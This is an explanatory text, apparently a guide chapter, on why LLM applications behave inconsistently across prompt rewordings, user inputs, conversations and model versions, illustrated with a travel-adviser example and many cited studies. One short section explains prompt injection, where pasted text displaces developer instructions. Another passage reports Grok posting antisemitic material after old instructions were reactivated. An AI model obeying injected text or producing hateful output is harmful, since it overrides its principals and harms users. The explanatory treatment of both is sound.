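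A repeatable output may still be wrong, and Suzuki did not measure how often the repeatable labels were correct. If the developer fixes the settings and the adviser's most probable answer about a visa is false, every customer who sends that request gets the false answer every time. Fixing the settings mainly helps with maintenance, because any change in the answer to a stored request must then come from something the developer changed. The output is repeatable only when the input is exactly the same, so a customer who writes "one week" instead of "seven days" may still get a different plan.

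## Changes to the wording and format of the prompt

The developer can also unintentionally change the adviser's answers by rewording or reformatting her instructions, for example by replacing "Keep a friendly tone" with "Be friendly" or giving each instruction its own line. Two prompts are *equivalent* if every answer that complies with one also complies with the other. Careful paraphrases normally keep a prompt equivalent, as do changes to spacing, punctuation or the order of unrelated instructions. Rephrasing and formatting made up about a quarter of all prompt changes in the version histories that Tafreshipour and colleagues studied.

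An equivalent edit to a prompt should not change the software's behaviour. Developers make most other edits, such as adding a rule about visas, to change the answers, and these edits should improve one behaviour without affecting the rest.

### Measuring prompt sensitivity

A common measure of sensitivity to equivalent edits is the *spread*, the gap between the best and the worst prompt. Researchers run *n* equivalent prompts *p₁*, …, *pₙ* on the same evaluation set, let *A*(*pᵢ*) be the accuracy with prompt *pᵢ*, and calculate

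spread = max *A*(*pᵢ*) − min *A*(*pᵢ*).

In an invented example, the travel adviser's original prompt might handle 84 of 100 stored requests correctly. A version with one instruction per line handles 81, a version with the budget rule first handles 88, and a paraphrase handles 79. The spread is 88 − 79 = 9 points. Some researchers instead report the standard deviation, about 3.4 points here, which depends less on the two extremes.

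Trying more versions can only widen the spread, so a spread from 30 versions is not comparable with one from four. Chance also adds to the spread. Adviser B, which fails one time in ten on every request, scores about 90 out of 100, give or take three. If its developer scored the same prompt ten times, the best and worst scores would typically differ by about nine points. She therefore has to rerun the unchanged prompt several times before she can attribute a nine-point spread to the wording.

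A small spread in success rates between wordings can hide changes in individual answers. Two wordings might each succeed on 80 of 100 requests but fail on different ones. The spread would then be zero, even though the outcome of up to 40 requests would depend on the wording. This seems to be common. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, analysed the results of four models and found that the interaction between phrasing and example accounted for 54% of the variability on individual examples. A single phrasing was rarely the best or the worst for all the examples.

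### Early results and the separator experiment

The best-known early result comes from Sclar and colleagues (2024), who varied only superficial formatting such as separators, capital letters and spaces. Sadrieh reports that the largest gap they found between equivalent formats was 76 percentage points. Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) studied paraphrases on a much larger scale, with 20 models, 39 tasks and 6.5 million test instances. Paraphrasing changed the models' ranking as well as their scores, so two teams that compare the same models with a single prompt each may choose different models if they word the prompt differently.

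Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, varied only the character separating the solved examples in a prompt. Such examples are commonly placed before a question to show a model what form the answer should take. The researchers tried 30 separators, including commas, hashes and question marks. Scores on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, varied by 18.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5 7B and 29.4 for Gemma 2 9B. By choosing the separator, the researchers could put any of these models in first place. Using a larger model did not help. On common-sense questions, scores varied by 40 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 29.1 for the 8B version.

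GPT-4o had the largest spread on MMLU, 45.6 points, scoring 78.6% with the best separator ("@") and 33.0% with the worst ("?"). This spread is misleading on its own because the worst score was about four standard deviations below the average. Across the 30 separators, the average was 69.3% and the standard deviation was 8.8 points, so a randomly chosen separator would usually have done far better than the worst one. On the open models, however, more natural choices such as "&" and "#" also caused large drops.

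The experiment applies most directly to prompts that contain examples, and the travel adviser's prompt has none. Su and colleagues found that models were more robust when the prompt stated which character separates the examples. Stating it raised Qwen2.5 7B's score by 14.2 points. When the prompt did not state the separator, a line break was a good choice.

### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring?

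A model may give a correct answer that the scoring program doesn't recognise. If the right option is "B" and the model writes "the second option, Paris", a program that looks for the letter B marks it wrong. Another common method for multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities that the model gives to the listed options and takes the highest, even if the model would have started its answer with some other word. A change of prompt can alter the form of the answer, which rigid scoring then records as a change in ability.

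In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. They scored the answers both by the usual rigid methods and with a model grader that compared each answer with the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under rigid scoring. The standard deviation was 28 points under rigid scoring and half a point with the grader.

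They also measured whether the models ranked in the same order under each template. In the table, a rank correlation of 1 means the order was identical under every template, and 0 means the orders were unrelated. The last column comes from people who checked one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation, rigid scoring | Rank correlation, model grader | Questions with the same result under all 12 templates |
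|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | not available | 0.81 | 88% |

Rule-based scoring for MATH, which recognises algebraically equivalent answers, was as stable as the model grader. This suggests that the problem is rigid rules rather than rule-based scoring in general.

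Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity may be more an artefact of evaluation than a flaw in the models. Their case is strong for average scores on these benchmarks but weaker for individual answers. Across all six benchmarks, 73% of the questions had the same result under every template, so on the other 27% at least one rewording changed whether the answer was right. These changes can cancel out in the average when a rewording helps on some questions and hurts on others, which fits Sadrieh's finding that the effect of a phrasing depends on the example.

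Rigid matching may also explain some of the lost points in the separator experiment. But Su and colleagues also examined the models' attention during a task that required looking up entries in a small dictionary. Good separators directed more attention to the relevant parts of the examples, so the separator seems to affect how the model processes the prompt as well as how it phrases the answer.

Whether a badly formatted answer is a real failure depends on how the answer is used. A student who asks a chatbot an exam question doesn't care whether the reply is "B" or "the second option", but the code behind the travel adviser's map draws nothing if the city names are in the wrong field. A formatting error that only distorts the score in a benchmark can therefore be a real fault in an application.

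A model grader also has a prompt. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports low agreement between a grader's verdicts when its instructions were paraphrased, although human annotators judged that the versions asked for the same evaluation. In Hua and colleagues' study, replacing Gemini 2.0 Flash with GPT-4o mini as the grader hardly changed the scores on ARC-Challenge, but their graders had an easier task than most because they could compare each answer with a known correct one. A grader that has to decide whether a travel plan is "well paced" has no correct answer to compare it with.

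### Measurements on newer models

The wording of a prompt can have almost no effect on newer models' performance on tasks they do very well. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), eight models answered 1,037 questions from the American law-school admission test with no special instructions, with an expert persona, and with a constrained answer format. GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8%, and Claude Opus 4 between 97.8% and 98.0%. No model showed a statistically reliable difference between prompts, though the strongest had little room to improve because they already answered nearly every question correctly.

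Prompt format also affected accuracy on a harder task, but in opposite directions for two models. *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (2026) covers 50 calculations for a small electricity network. The same change of format raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's average error by 73% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 13%. Claude's share of results within 5% of the right value stayed at 38%, so a developer who used that measure would have seen no effect. Fifty cases are too few to say much about either model in general, but the results suggest that formatting advice for one model may not suit another. For small models doing routine jobs inside agents, *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026) warns that an estimate from a single prompt is fragile and advises deployers to check reliability across several wordings.

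The most recent test, by Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, found no reliable effect from rewording the questions. The researchers wrote 285 short dilemmas in which a person or animal is in little danger and an object is about to be damaged. In one, steady rain falls on a healthy dog in a waterproof coat and on an unframed watercolour, and the model has to say which it would move first. To check whether the wording affected their results, the researchers had Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrite every question. Two other models rejected any rewrite that changed the meaning or barely changed the words, which left 262 rewrites.

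Four models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3, answered each accepted rewrite four times. The rate at which they put the person or animal first changed by between −5.6 and +2.1 points. The researchers also compared the share of questions on which this choice appeared at least once in four answers. All eight confidence intervals included zero.

This is good evidence that the researchers' main finding did not depend on one phrasing, but weaker evidence that wording has no effect. For the model Jev 1.13, the interval ran from a fall of 22 points to a rise of 10, so a substantial effect could have gone undetected. The comparison also concerns overall rates, which can stay the same while individual answers change. Li and colleagues reworded only the question, keeping a one-line standing instruction fixed, and they say their result doesn't cover arbitrary rewording.

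### An explanation from calculus

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a mathematical account of why equivalent prompts can lead to different outputs. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer turns the prompt into a long list of numbers called a *hidden state*. Let **h**₀ and **h**₁ be the hidden states of two equivalent prompts at some layer, Δ**h** = **h**₁ − **h**₀ their difference, and π(*y* | **h**) the probability that the next token is *y*. A first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a curve by its tangent, gives

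log π(*y* | **h**₁) − log π(*y* | **h**₀) ≈ ∇ log π(*y* | **h**₀) · Δ**h**.

The gradient ∇ log π records how quickly the log probability changes as each number in the hidden state changes. The product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths, so under this approximation

|log π(*y* | **h**₁) − log π(*y* | **h**₀)| ≤ ‖∇ log π(*y* | **h**₀)‖ × ‖Δ**h**‖.

If either length were close to zero, the two prompts would have to give nearly the same probability. In Llama 3.2 3B, however, Liu and Chu found that the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost nothing in the first layer to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but not enough to stop the bound from rising. If the gradient had a length of 0.01 (an invented value) at a distance of 70, the bound would be 0.7, which would allow a token's probability to double or halve. An image classifier they examined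 for comparison moved pictures of the same class closer together through most of its layers.

The bound rose and fell with an existing measure of prompt sensitivity, which supports the account. Sensitivity fell when Liu and Chu forced the two hidden states to be equal at one layer, but this is partly guaranteed by the intervention, which removes a difference that would otherwise reach the later layers.

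The account has serious limits. A Taylor approximation is reliable only over short distances, and the main finding is that the distances become large. A high upper bound also allows a large change but doesn't imply one, because the difference between the prompts may point in a direction that hardly affects the token in question. The models had at most four billion parameters and included GPT-2, so it is unclear how well the account fits current commercial models. It is best read as an explanation of why these models aren't guaranteed to respond the same way to equivalent prompts. A developer can't use it to predict which rewording will cause trouble.

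### Improvements that make something else worse

An edit that adds new content can do harm even when it looks like plain good advice. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, tested five versions of a prompt on three tasks with 30 cases each:

- extracting details such as invoice amounts into JSON, a standard text format with named fields
- answering questions from supplied documents, with citations
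- following exact instructions, such as a set number of bullet points

The baseline prompt contained only the task and a minimal system prompt. The other versions added a short reminder to follow instructions, a list of generic rules after the task, a fuller "improved" system prompt, or general guidance written to avoid conflicting with the required format and sources. Two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, ran each case once at temperature zero, and code checked the answers. The table gives the number of cases out of 30 that passed every check.

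| Model and task | Baseline | Reminder | Generic rules | Improved system prompt | Non-conflicting guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, extraction | 0 | 0 | 2 | 28 | 29 |
| Llama 3, documents | 19 | 19 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| Llama 3, instructions | 20 | 20 | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| Qwen 2.5, extraction | 4 | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
| Qwen 2.5, documents | 26 | 24 | 9 | 16 | 21 |
| Qwen 2.5, instructions | 20 | 20 | 17 | 19 | 23 |

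The generic rules raised Qwen's extraction score from 4 to 22 and cut its document score from 26 to 9. A developer who had tested only extraction would have released the rules with confidence. The same rules slightly raised Llama's document score, so one model's results would not have predicted the other's.

Only the larger differences deserve much weight. With 30 cases, chance could easily explain Llama's drop from 19 to 16. The document checks looked for citation markers and expected words, not for whether the citations supported the claims. Commey wrote the prompts, cases and checks himself, and he acknowledges that a better baseline might have reduced or reversed some of the differences. Even with these limitations, the drop from 26 to 9 doesn't look like an accident, but the experiment can't show how often generic advice hurts a larger model.

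Advice on writing prompts can also go out of date. Willison reports that the system prompt of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code recently shrank by 80%, and that lists of things not to do can make the latest models' results worse.

### Prompt changes that harmed products

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a line that the company added to Claude Code's system prompt on 16 April 2026 to make Claude Opus 4.7 less wordy. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless the task required more. Anthropic had tested the change internally for several weeks, and its evaluations showed no regressions.

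Users were already complaining that Claude Code had got worse. While investigating, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt to measure each line's effect, a method called *ablation*, and ran a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company reverted the prompt on 20 April, four days after the change.

A drop of this size is very hard to notice by reading outputs, because a developer can't tell the extra failures from the ones that occurred before. The diagnosis was harder because Anthropic had also lowered the default amount of reasoning in March, and a bug was making the agent forget its earlier reasoning in some sessions. The three problems affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the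 system prompt.

In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic material on the social network X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes the company's explanation that an update to other code had reactivated outdated instructions for 16 hours. xAI identified the lines responsible by ablation. According to its statement, which Willison (2025) also quotes, these included instructions not to fear offending people who are politically correct and to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering.

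In this case, a change to the harness altered the prompt. A team that reviewed every edit to its prompt file could have missed the mistake, because it was in the code that decided which instructions to send. xAI had promised two months earlier to publish its prompts, but Willison found that the published history did not include the line about political correctness. To catch a fault like this, a developer has to record the complete text that the model receives.

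### Constraining the output to a schema

Developers can remove many formatting failures by restricting what the model can write. A *schema* lists the fields an answer must contain and what each may hold, for example a whole number for the length of a trip. With schema-constrained output, the software works out before each token which tokens could still lead to a valid answer. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and samples as usual.

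Enforcing an output format with a constraint is much stronger than asking for the format in the prompt. With the baseline prompt in Commey's experiment, Llama 3 failed all 30 extraction cases and Qwen 2.5 failed 26, often because they added explanations or formatting marks around the JSON. A correctly implemented constraint prevents such additions and guarantees that a finished answer has the right structure, but an answer that hits a length limit may still break off.

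Output in the required format can still be wrong, and the constraint can hide uncertainty. Suppose a field for "visa required" accepts only "yes" or "no". Without the constraint, the model might start with "depends" with probability 0.6, "yes" with 0.3 and "no" with 0.1. Once the software removes "depends", the probabilities of "yes" and "no" become 0.75 and 0.25, and the customer gets a definite answer where the model would probably have produced "depends". Adding "unknown" to the permitted values gives the model an option for uncertain cases. Rewording the prompt can still change the probabilities of the permitted values, and so change the answer.

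### Training models to be less sensitive

Companies that train models can show them the same task in many wordings. Training adjusts each of a model's parameters up or down, and Sadrieh found that different wordings of an example often adjust the same parameter in opposite directions. This happened with at least two wordings for 57% of the parameters, and averaging the adjustments across wordings reduced their size by about a fifth.

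His remedy adapts methods for merging separately trained models. For each parameter, it finds the prevailing direction of change across the wordings and averages only the changes in that direction. If the changes for three wordings are +3, +2 and −1, the plain average is about 1.3, while the merged value is 2.5, the average of +3 and +2. When all of a model's parameters were trained, this method nearly halved the variance between wordings on individual examples, with little loss of accuracy. Simply mixing paraphrases into the training data gave the best accuracy but did not reliably reduce that variance.

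Training a model on several question formats also helps it cope with changes in format. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rewrote 11,842 multiple-choice questions as true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions. Before training, GLM4-9B answered 12.08% of the test questions correctly in all four formats. Training on all four raised this to 19.61%, while training on multiple-choice questions alone made little difference. Rewriting about 30% of the training questions often achieved most of the gain.

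Part of the remaining inconsistency reflects difficulty rather than the format itself, because a guess is right half the time on a true-or-false question and almost never on an open one. Even after training, Liu and colleagues' model failed in at least one format on about four questions in five. Both methods also require access to the model's parameters, so a developer who rents a commercial model depends on the provider to apply them.

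## Changes in what users send

The travel adviser's developer has mostly tested her prompt on requests for a week in China, a weekend in Rome with children and a week in Japan. She wrote these requests herself, in full English sentences that name the destination and the length of the trip. Her customers write on their phones, leave out details, paste in whole emails and change their minds. The adviser can fail on their requests even if the prompt, the model and the harness stay the same, as in these invented cases.

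| What differs | What a customer sends | How the adviser fails |
|---|---|---|
| Typos | "Weekend in Grenada, flying from Madrid" | It plans a trip to the Caribbean island instead of the Spanish city of Granada |
| Phrasing | "Any paperwork I should sort out for Beijing?" | It recommends travel insurance and never mentions visas |
| Length | A 12-page tour programme with a side trip to Hong Kong on page 9 | It overlooks the side trip and says a single-entry visa is enough |
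| Language | A request in German | It answers in German, and the map stays empty because the code looks for "Day 1" and finds "Tag 1" |
| Missing information | "Plan my holiday for next week" | It picks a destination, because the prompt tells it to give a full plan without asking questions |
| Several messages | A week in China, then "we're bringing a toddler" | It adds a playground but keeps the four-hour hike along the Great Wall |

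The German request reveals a fault in the harness, and the request with no destination reveals one in the developer's instructions. Her three test requests would not have revealed either fault.

### Typos, spacing and paraphrases

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, took questions from existing benchmarks and changed their surface without changing the right answers. They made four kinds of change:

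- word-level changes, such as typos, extra spaces, missing short words, and words split in two or run together
- padding, which puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the text
- additions, such as a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanation
- paraphrases written by GPT-4o

The instruction telling the models how to mark answers stayed the same, so most of these changes are more like differences between users than like a developer rewording her prompt. The table shows accuracy on six sets of multiple-choice questions, then the points lost to the most harmful change of each kind.

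| Model | Original accuracy | Word-level | Padding | Additions | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 75.7% | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
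| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Word-level changes lowered every model's score by between 6.5 and 9.4 points, and the commercial models did little better than the small open ones. Putting quotation marks around the text caused the largest drop in the table, 21.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model. A single change of any kind altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases.

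The typos were much denser than in most real messages, because the default setting gave each word a 50% chance of getting one. On two large open models, accuracy fell fairly steadily as the number of typos increased, so one misspelling should reduce accuracy far less than the table suggests. But real messages can also combine several kinds of damage. On one benchmark, some pairs of changes cut Qwen 3 8B's accuracy by up to about 45%.

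Very few of the changes made a question unanswerable. A model grader checked 2,400 examples of the riskiest word-level changes and found five that had lost crucial information.

A model can also copy a user's mistakes into its output. On a set of programming problems, word-level changes cut Qwen 3 32B's success rate from 37% to under 1%. This was largely because the model repeated the broken words in its code, where a variable called "numbe r" doesn't work. The travel adviser would have the same problem if it copied "Shangai" into the field that the map code reads.

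Paraphrases did little harm to any model except GPT-5, but GPT-4o wrote them and may have made the questions tidier. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) found larger losses with two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each model rewrote about 600 school science questions from the ARC benchmark for the other to answer, and accuracy fell by 6 to 10 points. Bad paraphrases probably caused some of that loss, since a manual check found rewrites that had added or dropped information.

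### Hard questions and brittle answers

Romanou and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in results comes from the difficulty of the questions and how much from their wording. Let *Y* be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, *D* the question and *P* the version of its wording. Then

Var(*Y*) = Var_D(E_P[*Y* | *D*]) + E_D[Var_P(*Y* | *D*)].

The first term is large if some questions are consistently easy and others consistently hard. The second is large if the result for a single question changes between versions. Suppose the travel adviser succeeds on all four versions of one question and on two of the four versions of another. The total variance is 0.1875, of which 0.0625 comes from difficulty and 0.125 from wording, so wording accounts for two thirds.

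In the experiment, wording accounted for roughly half the variance for most open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. These shares are upper limits, because the researchers ran each version only once and could not separate the effect of wording from random variation between runs. With one run per version, Adviser B, whose failures are all random, would have a share close to 100%.

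Extra computation at run time improved accuracy more than robustness. When Claude Opus 4.5 reasoned step by step before answering, its average loss from three word-level changes fell only from 2.79 points to 2.38. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning throughout, so its losses might be smaller with more reasoning.

### Requests spread over several messages

Users often reveal what they want over several messages. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measured the resulting drop in performance by splitting 600 complete instructions into pieces. In one arithmetic problem, the first message asks how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight, and later messages add how many snowballs he makes per hour, how many he wants and how fast they melt. GPT-4o mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. The study tested 15 models on six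 kinds of task, including programming, database queries and summaries, and ran each instruction ten times in each format.

Every model did worse on every task when the information came in pieces over several messages, with an average relative drop of 39%. When given all the pieces as a list in one message, the models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so splitting the information had lost little of it. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, spreading the information over just two messages was enough to lower performance.

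The models mainly became less consistent. Scores in their best runs fell by 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs of the same instruction more than doubled, to about 50 points. Models tended to answer before they had all the facts, fill the gaps with assumptions and build on their own earlier answers. The travel adviser does this when it keeps the hike from its first plan after learning about the toddler.

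The simulated conversations were easier than real ones in some ways, because the simulated user eventually supplied every fact and the conversation ended as soon as the model gave a correct answer. But the simulated user didn't object to wrong assumptions, as a real customer might.

### Newer models in conversation

The paper won an award at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. In *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*, Kamath, Artzi and colleagues (2026) mention concerns that the models it tested were dated, but consider its conclusions still relevant. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test on newer models and found that the loss in accuracy had shrunk from 39% to 33%. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10 to 20%.

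Results from other repetitions vary widely. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used four of the six tasks and found that GPT-5.2's average fell from 91% to 48.5%. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used all six and measured losses of 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5 and 22.4 for the small model Qwen3-14B. Newer models may explain only part of the smaller losses in the second study. The set-up also made a difference, since GPT-4o lost 19.3 points there but about 28 in the original test.

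Programming seems to have improved most. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026), GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 kept at least 85% accuracy on programming tasks in every multi-message condition, but lost more on databases, tool calls and mathematics. Across all eight models tested, discussion that left the task unchanged still lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. Proposing a change and then rejecting it lowered accuracy by 8.1 points, so a customer who considers adding Shanghai and decides against it may get a less accurate result.

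Reasoning may help more than it did in 2025, when Laban and colleagues saw no benefit. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a different test of long dialogues, reports gains of 7 to 14 points from turning reasoning on. Evidence from real people's questions is scarcer. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses patients' questions, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next, but the follow-up questions may have been harder.

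### What the harness can do about long conversations

The harness can restate the customer's requirements before the model answers. In Laban and colleagues' test on four tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0% with the original instruction and 59.1% when the same information was split across several messages. Adding a final message that repeated all the pieces raised the score to 76.6%, but in a real application the last message can't be identified in advance. Repeating everything so far in every message avoids that problem, though it raised the score only to 65.3%.

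Liu and colleagues instead had a second model rewrite the conversation as one complete request and sent only that to the model doing the task. GPT-5.2 then scored 72.6%. They argue that larger models alone can't solve the problem because users leave out information about what they want. Missing information doesn't explain these results well, because the model has every fact it needs by the last message, and it has little trouble when the same facts come in a single list.

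Deleting the model's earlier answers is riskier. Li and colleagues replaced them with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. On tasks with a right or wrong result, this corrected 303 of 595 wrong answers but made 195 of 1,329 right answers wrong. Some of these results might have changed on a rerun anyway, and performance on programming tasks got worse overall.

If the application looks up documents, the harness also has to turn the conversation into a search query. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) split 750 questions into conversations and tested ten models with seven search methods. Answer quality fell by 16.3% when the search used only the latest message and by 11.7% when it used all the user's messages so far. If a customer's latest message is "make it ten days", a search for those words will not find China's entry rules.

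### Instructions inside the input

The developer's instructions, the customer's message and anything the customer pastes all reach the model as one sequence of text, and only training makes the model give the developer's instructions priority. Ordinary software can separate instructions from input more strictly. For example, a program can pass a customer's name to a database as a value, and the database will store it without ever running it as a command.

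Text in an input can therefore displace an instruction without anybody intending it. Suppose a customer pastes an email from a tour company that ends with "Please keep replies to one sentence." The adviser may apply that line to its own answer and leave out the visa reminder its prompt asks for. Planting such text deliberately is called prompt injection. Limits in the harness, such as leaving out a booking tool, hold in either case.

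### Collecting realistic requests

Once the adviser has customers, the developer can draw a random sample from its logs, after removing passport numbers and other personal details. The logs show how people write, but only the people who use the adviser as it is now. German speakers may have left after one bad answer, and regular customers may have learned which requests work. Support tickets, by contrast, overrepresent failures, since people mostly write them when something has gone wrong.

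Logged conversations are also hard to reuse. If a customer's second message answers a question from the old adviser, it may make no sense after the new adviser's reply. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their experiment, which kept the user's messages fixed while the model's answers changed.

Sorting the sample into types, such as domestic trips, foreign trips and questions about paperwork, shows which kinds of request are missing from the evaluation set. But a group's overall success rate can hide the cases that matter, such as adviser A's double-entry trips, and sorting by destination can miss problems that depend on a request's language or length.

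Before launch, the developer can ask a model to write variants of her requests or to play a customer. The resulting messages tend to be too easy. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) found that simulated users wrote wordier messages, made fewer grammatical errors and disclosed more information than real users. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), 39.2% of simulated users' messages contained polite phrases such as "please", compared with 19.9% of real users'.

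Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people carry out 165 customer-service tasks with an agent and compared them with 31 simulated users. The simulated users were too cooperative, so the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. More capable models did not necessarily make more realistic users. Variants are therefore better for finding failures than for estimating how often they will happen. Tests that a model generates from the prompt alone may also miss subjects the developer never thought to mention.

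### When the mix of requests changes

Suppose the adviser succeeds on 95% of common requests and 60% of rare ones, such as trips with a second entry into China. If rare requests make up 10% of traffic, the overall success rate is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%.

An airline then starts selling cheap stopovers in Hong Kong, and the rare requests rise to 30% of traffic. The rate becomes

0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 60% = 84.5%.

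The share of customers who get a bad answer has risen from 8.5% to 15.5%, although the adviser handles each kind of request as well as before.

An evaluation set that mirrors the original traffic gives little warning of this. Only four of forty requests would be rare, and a success rate of 60% measured on four requests has a standard error of about 24 percentage points. With twenty common and twenty rare requests, the standard error for the rare ones falls to about 11 points. The overall success rate on that set would be 77.5%, which is lower than the actual rate in either month, so the developer has to weight the two success rates by each kind's share of real traffic.

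She can repeat that calculation from each month's logs without running the adviser again, as long as the 95% and 60% rates still hold. The rates may change if the stopover customers also write longer messages or use other languages, so she needs to add some of their requests to the set and measure again.

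## Changes of model version

Even if nobody edits the travel adviser's prompt and customers keep sending the same kinds of request, a different model may start answering them. This can happen in four ways:

- The application asks for a general model name, and the provider points that name at a new version.
- The provider retires the version that the application uses.
- The developer moves to a newer version deliberately, usually because it is better or cheaper.
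- The provider changes the software or hardware that runs the model but keeps the version's name.

*(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2023) gives an early example of a provider changing the model behind a general name. OpenAI had updated gpt-3.5-turbo twice by November 2023. An application that used the name kept running without an error, but its answers came from a different model. A developer could avoid the next switch by pinning the dated snapshot gpt-3.5-turbo-0613, but only until OpenAI retired it.

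### How long a pinned version lasts

Some pinned versions last little more than a year. *AI モデルの廃止・停止日の一覧（OpenAI・Claude・Gemini）*, oaoage's Japanese table of retirement dates compiled from the providers' official pages, lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 for retirement on 30 November 2026, two months after Anthropic announced the retirement. The date applies to both the general name and the snapshot dated 29 September 2025, so a developer who pinned that snapshot on its first day had 14 months before its retirement date.

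From 1 December 2026, Google automatically redirects requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, at the newer model's price. Applications keep working after the redirect, whereas switching a version off stops them with an error that somebody will notice. A developer who missed the announcement may therefore first hear of the change from customers.

OpenAI scheduled 17 model names for shutdown on 23 October 2026, according to Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026). One was gpt-4-0613, a snapshot from June 2023. The list also included *fine-tuned* models, which customers had trained further on their own examples. A developer who loses one of these has to train a replacement as well as retest the prompt.

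Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that OpenAI will remove GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions from its developer service on 14 January 2027. A developer who pinned the April 2025 snapshot of GPT-4.1 can therefore use it for 21 months. Digital Matters' *The Next OpenAI API Shutoff* (2026) gives 1 April 2027 as the removal date for GPT-5.1.

### How a better average hides regressions

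Suppose the developer has 1,000 stored requests, and the adviser handles 850 of them correctly. A new model version fixes 70 of the 150 failures but breaks 40 of the requests that used to work. The adviser now handles 880 correctly, so accuracy rises from 85% to 88%, even though 4.7% of the previously correct requests now fail.

The rise in accuracy from 85% to 88% shows only that the update repaired 30 more requests than it broke. If all 120 requests that fail after the update also failed before it, the update broke nothing. If none of them did, the update repaired all 150 old failures and broke 120 other requests, which is 14% of the previously correct cases.

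Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call each newly broken case a *negative flip*. They define the negative flip rate as

Pr(new version wrong | old version right),

which is 40/850 in the example. Other researchers divide by all the cases, which gives 4.0%, so their rates look lower for the same update.

Random variation also produces apparent regressions. If the developer of adviser B, whose failures are all random, runs the stored requests twice without changing anything, about 10% of those that succeed the first time will fail the second. A rate of 4.7% could therefore be entirely noise, so she needs to rerun the unchanged version for comparison, as with a reworded prompt.

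### ChatGPT in 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known study of model drift, compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran as delivered and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10%.

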